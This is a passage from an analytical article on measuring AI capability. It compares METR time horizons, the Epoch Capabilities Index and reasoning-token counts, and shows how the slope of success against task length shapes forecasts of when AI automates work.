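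Researchers can also estimate difficulty from human time and then correct the estimate using AI results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this in a reanalysis that lets each task be easier or harder than its length suggests. Its 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. METR wrote in March 2026 that it hadn't yet explored such models thoroughly, but thought they were unlikely to move its results outside their existing confidence intervals.

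### A scale without human time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use human time at all. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who treated each benchmark as if it were a single task:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Each model has a capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$, which corresponds to a task's discrimination. The aim is to compare models that never took the same tests, including old models that fail every current benchmark and new ones that have saturated the old benchmarks. The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index later grew to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

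The scale has two fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates what a score means with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models of similar capability, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

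The index doesn't use human completion times, but its scores correlate closely with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the models' time horizons. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon when the index launched.

This agreement is weak evidence that longer tasks are harder, because it compares models, not tasks. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two measures of progress will rise together. Scores on GPQA Diamond accounted for 75% of the variation in horizons, even though the time humans took on a GPQA Diamond question hardly predicted whether the strongest models would fail it.

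The index also can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another over the long run. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't support this comparison, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. The scores can show a model's relative strengths. For example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests.

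### One order of difficulty for people and another for AI

Reducing capability to one number also hides differences in which tasks models do well on. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

The problem gets worse when people are placed on the same scale as models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) adds human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both. If the puzzles also take people less time than the science questions, a scale based on human time would have the same problem,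 because it would rank the puzzles as easier for AI.

The lab replaced the single ability with four: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. This predicted left-out scores much better. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, mainly on work as an agent. That is the ability closest to long professional projects, and the human scores for it rest on only a handful of measurements.

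### Counting reasoning tokens

A task's length could also be measured without timing people, by counting the reasoning tokens a model needs to solve it. The count should come from successful attempts, since a stuck model can write pages of reasoning. Using the shortest successful attempt also leaves out needless repetition.

This measure would capture the work of carrying out a solution but not the difficulty of finding one. It would rate the olympiad problem about Turbo the snail, which has a short solution but which Grok 4 kept failing, as easier than the rotated parabola problem, which the models solved reliably with a long calculation. Token counts also depend on the model. If a developer trains a model to reason more briefly, every task gets shorter by this measure, whether or not the model fails less often.

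The length of a solution gives some indication of how difficult a problem is for people. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, gave six language models 1,000 problems from each of two collections of contest mathematics, HARP and Omni-MATH. They then measured how well different features accounted for the difficulty ratings that experts had given the problems.

| Feature | Variation in ratings explained, HARP | Variation in ratings explained, Omni-MATH |
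|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answer was correct | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Length of the model's solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Length of the problem itself | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Correctness and solution length together | 25.2% | 9.3% |

Solution length tracked the experts' ratings slightly better than accuracy did, but neither tracked them well. On Omni-MATH, problem length tracked the ratings better than solution length did, and measuring it doesn't require running a model.

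The relation between solution length and rated difficulty disappeared on 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates. The correlation was below 0.1, and the models' accuracy was about the same at all three difficulty levels. These problems cover only the top of the difficulty scale, which could weaken any correlation, but human scores still had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings.

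The six models were older or small, and none was a reasoning model, so their solutions may be a poor guide to how much current models need to write. Helzerman and colleagues also measured agreement with human ratings, which does not show whether the number of tokens predicts AI failure better than human time does. Testing that would require both measures for the same tasks.

### New tasks and arbitrary units

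A scale built from AI results can't rate a task until AI systems have tried it, and its ratings are unreliable for tasks that nearly all of them fail. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason. Human time doesn't depend on AI results, so an architect can estimate that a project will take six months before anyone has given it to an AI system, although the estimate may be wrong. Predictions from task descriptions can partly make up for missing AI results, but they work less well on unfamiliar benchmarks.

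The ratings also depend on which models and tests go into the calculation. If model C in the first example had trained mainly on contracts, finding the flaw might have been rated easier than reconciling the accounts. Splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight in the ECI without changing the questions. BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's index put Gemini first, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the two use different mixes of benchmarks. They found that deleting half of their results at random hardly changed the order of task difficulties, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This shows that the method works well with missing data, but random deletion doesn't test what would happen with a different kind of model or task.

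The units have no meaning outside the scale. In the first example, multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every discrimination by 10 would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" but considers differences between them meaningful, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Even that depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, because another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

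The choice of unit can change how fast progress appears to be. Suppose three successive models score 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI, and every 5 points doubles the time horizon. If the first model has a horizon of one hour, the others have horizons of 4 and 16 hours. The two steps are equal in ECI points, but in hours the second is four times as large as the first. We can't tell from the benchmark scores which description is right.

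Hours are meaningful even to people who have never seen the benchmarks. A manager can't tell from an ECI of 150 whether to give a system the quarterly accounts. If the system has a four-hour horizon, the manager could start by comparing that with how long the accounts take an employee, provided that success on accounting tasks falls steeply as they get longer.

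## What does a weak link do to forecasts built on task length?

Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do work of a given length. They take the current horizon $h$, choose a target $H$, and count the doublings between them. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$\text{months to target} = D\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, 7.4 doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At one doubling every seven months, closing that gap would take a little over four years. METR's own extrapolation gave 2030. Growth has since sped up. In November 2026, the best models had a horizon of about a working week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the remaining two doublings would take about seven months, which moves the date to mid-2027.

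Whether or not that date is right, the calculation makes sense for software, where success falls steeply as tasks get longer. It goes wrong in fields where success barely changes with task length, because the doubling time depends on how steeply success falls as well as on how fast AI is improving.

### How the slope sets the doubling time

Suppose the log-odds of success fall by $b$ for every tenfold increase in human time $t$, and rise by $d$ every month as new models come out. After $m$ months,

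$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + d\,m - b\,\log_{10} t$$

where $a$ is a constant. Doubling the human time lowers the log-odds by $b \log_{10} 2$, or $0.301\,b$. Progress makes up for this loss after

$$D = \frac{0.301\,b}{d}$$

months, which is the doubling time. A flatter curve has a smaller $b$ and therefore a shorter doubling time, even if the models improve no faster.

In its July 2026 revision, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a doubling time of 2.7 months for the best models of each period on the MIT survey's occupational tasks. For these models, the slope $b$ is 0.308, slightly steeper than the 0.27 for all models. Their log-odds rise by 0.411 a year, so the monthly gain $d$ is about 0.034. With the slope of 1.08 that the MIT researchers found in METR's software data, the same monthly gain would double the horizon every 9.5 months. With METR's average slope of about 2.0, doubling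 would take about 17.5 months.

Doubling times can even misrank two fields by how fast AI is improving in them. METR found in January 2026 that software horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is slower than the MIT figure. But at that pace, the log-odds of success rise by 0.9 a year if the slope is 1.08, and by 1.7 if it is 2.0. AI was therefore improving two to four times as fast on the software tasks as on the MIT tasks.

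Extending the fitted line soon makes the MIT horizon meaningless. On that line, the 50% horizon grows from about 30 hours in spring 2024 to about 1,400 hours, or eight working months, in summer 2025, while success on 90-minute tasks rises from 60% to a little over 70%. By the start of 2030, the horizon would be more than 100,000 years, but AI would still fail about 9% of 40-hour tasks.

### Horizons or success rates?

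Mertens and colleagues point out that a tiny upward shift of an almost flat curve would produce an extremely short doubling time with virtually no additional automation. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between spring 2024 and summer 2025, depending on task length. Although their estimate of the 80% horizon was doubling in that period, it never went above about five minutes.

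The two measures disagree about the quality of the work, too.

| Required quality | Horizon doubles every | Failure rate halves every | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years | 88–97% |
| Average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years | 85–96% |
| Superior | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years | 78–91% |

AI is improving fastest at superior work when measured by doubling time, but slowest when measured by how long failures take to halve. Neither column alone is enough to show where AI is improving fastest, because the curve for superior work is flatter, which shortens the doubling time, and failures start from a higher level, which makes them slower to halve.

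The projections in the last column continue the trend in log-odds, and Mertens and colleagues call them an upper bound. They see several reasons for a slowdown, including the cost of more computing power and signs that algorithms are improving more slowly. The projections also depend on the far end of the S-shaped curve, where the survey has little data, although a second type of curve gave similar results. Even if the trend holds, near-perfect success at average quality might not come until 2035. If raters wrongly reject 5% of good answers, measured success can't pass 95%. As with the 60% success rate measured so far, 90% success in 2030 wouldn't mean that AI could take over 90% of the work.

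Success rates also have a weakness, since they can't go above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that a time horizon is a transformation of the error rate, and that the same progress can look very different on the two measures. In the simple chain of steps, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% hardly changes a chart of step accuracy but doubles the 50% horizon. The horizon is the better measure for someone who needs long chains completed.

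Nguyen and Fithian suggest a chart that doesn't require choosing between the two measures. For several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, it shows each model's chance of success against its release date. If human time predicts difficulty, the lines for different lengths are far apart. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of 16-hour ones. On the MIT curve for summer 2025, the figures are 76% and 65%. A forecaster can extend each line separately and see how much the forecast depends on task length. Nguyen and Fithian admit that exponential progress is harder to see on such a chart and that its log-odds scale isn't intuitive.

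### Short tasks late, long tasks early

A forecast based on time horizons predicts that AI will automate short tasks before long ones. If task length is only weakly linked to AI success, the predicted dates for short and long tasks are closer together. Suppose AI succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks in two fields in spring 2024, and its log-odds of success improve at the MIT pace in both. One field has the MIT slope and the other has METR's average software slope. AI then reaches 90% success at the times below.

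| Human completion time | MIT slope (0.308 per tenfold) | Software slope (2.0 per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Early 2028 | Already in 2024 |
| 90 minutes | Late 2028 | Late 2028 |
| 8 hours | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| 40 hours | Late 2029 | Late 2035 |

In the field with the flat curve, everything from a ten-minute job to a week's work reaches 90% within a two-year span. A forecast that used the software slope there would put the short jobs about four years too early and the week-long ones about six years too late. Workers in such a field would also gain little by moving to longer projects. But this applies to real week-long jobs only if the flat slope does, which is uncertain because the MIT survey asked for at most 700 words on each job.

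Some kinds of work can depart much further from the expected order. In 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why they hadn't taken over email, since most messages take less than an hour to write. The models could write a good email, but they didn't know what two people had agreed in conversation, or whether the recipient of a job offer wanted the job. A forecaster relying on the one-hour horizon would have expected them to take over email too early. The same forecaster would have expected them to need more time before they could find information in texts that take most people days to read, which they could already do.

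AI can be even further behind on physical work. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, when its software horizon was about two hours.

Chess shows how task length in one field can fail to predict progress in another. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days, and modern ones have horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to human time was speculative, but even an accurate one would not have helped predict when computers could do an accountant's job.

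The required success rate matters more than length when the curve is flat. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. At the MIT pace, going from 50% to 80% on tasks of any given length takes 3.4 years, and going from 50% to 98% takes 9.5. On software tasks, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling and a horizon that doubles every 131 days, the same steps take about 10 months and 2.3 years. (These figures assume that the S-shaped curve holds at 98%, where METR doesn't have enough tasks to check it.)

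Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated. METR reasons that a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will take longer to fix each failure.

### Could horizons still grow exponentially everywhere?

Horizons may differ widely between fields and still grow exponentially in all of them. If so, a short horizon today mostly means that the field will reach a given horizon later. A field whose horizon is one-fiftieth of software's is 5.6 doublings behind, or a little under two years at four months per doubling. METR found roughly this gap between computer use and software in 2025, when the two horizons were growing at similar rates.

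METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, and suggested that even fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week in that time takes about ten doublings, or one every six months. The horizon on the mock AIME was doubling about twice as fast, every three months or so. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months, a rate that gives only three doublings in five years.

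Computer use seems to have kept up. A line through Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the older and newer OSWorld tests crosses 50% at a task length of about 17 minutes, up from the 1 to 2.5 minutes implied by METR's 2025 estimates. That would mean the length has doubled every four to five months. This supports METR's side, but it is only a rough check because the newer test also has harder content.

Exponential growth doesn't show that human time measures difficulty, though. Rearranging the formula for the log-odds gives the 50% horizon directly:

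$$h = 10^{(a + d\,m)/b}$$

If the log-odds improve steadily, the horizon grows exponentially whether the slope is steep or almost flat. The MIT horizon also grows exponentially, though it is close to useless. On OSWorld and the other tests where METR had to assume a slope of 0.6, the doubling time also depends partly on that assumption.

METR's data covers few fields where AI has short time horizons, so it doesn't show whether such fields generally catch up or stagnate. Benchmark makers may also favor fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slow ones. The point at which whole jobs can be automated will probably depend on the last skills AI learns, and benchmarks may not cover those skills at all.

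The shape of the trend is uncertain even in software. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted METR's horizons with a curve that levels off and argued that the data supported it about as well as exponential growth. Growth has been faster since the paper appeared in February 2026, which counts against an early plateau but not a later one. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared four growth curves that fitted the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

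Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, on the grounds that an AI able to do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI could automate coding, includes a setting for how much easier or harder each new doubling becomes. According to METR, changing that setting alone can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to choose between the values.

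The relation between human time and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay the same beyond the 30 hours that METR's older suite covered. It could flatten, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steeper. Most months-long projects also involve other people, but METR's older tasks were all self-contained and included no feedback from a manager. METR therefore couldn't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need such feedback.
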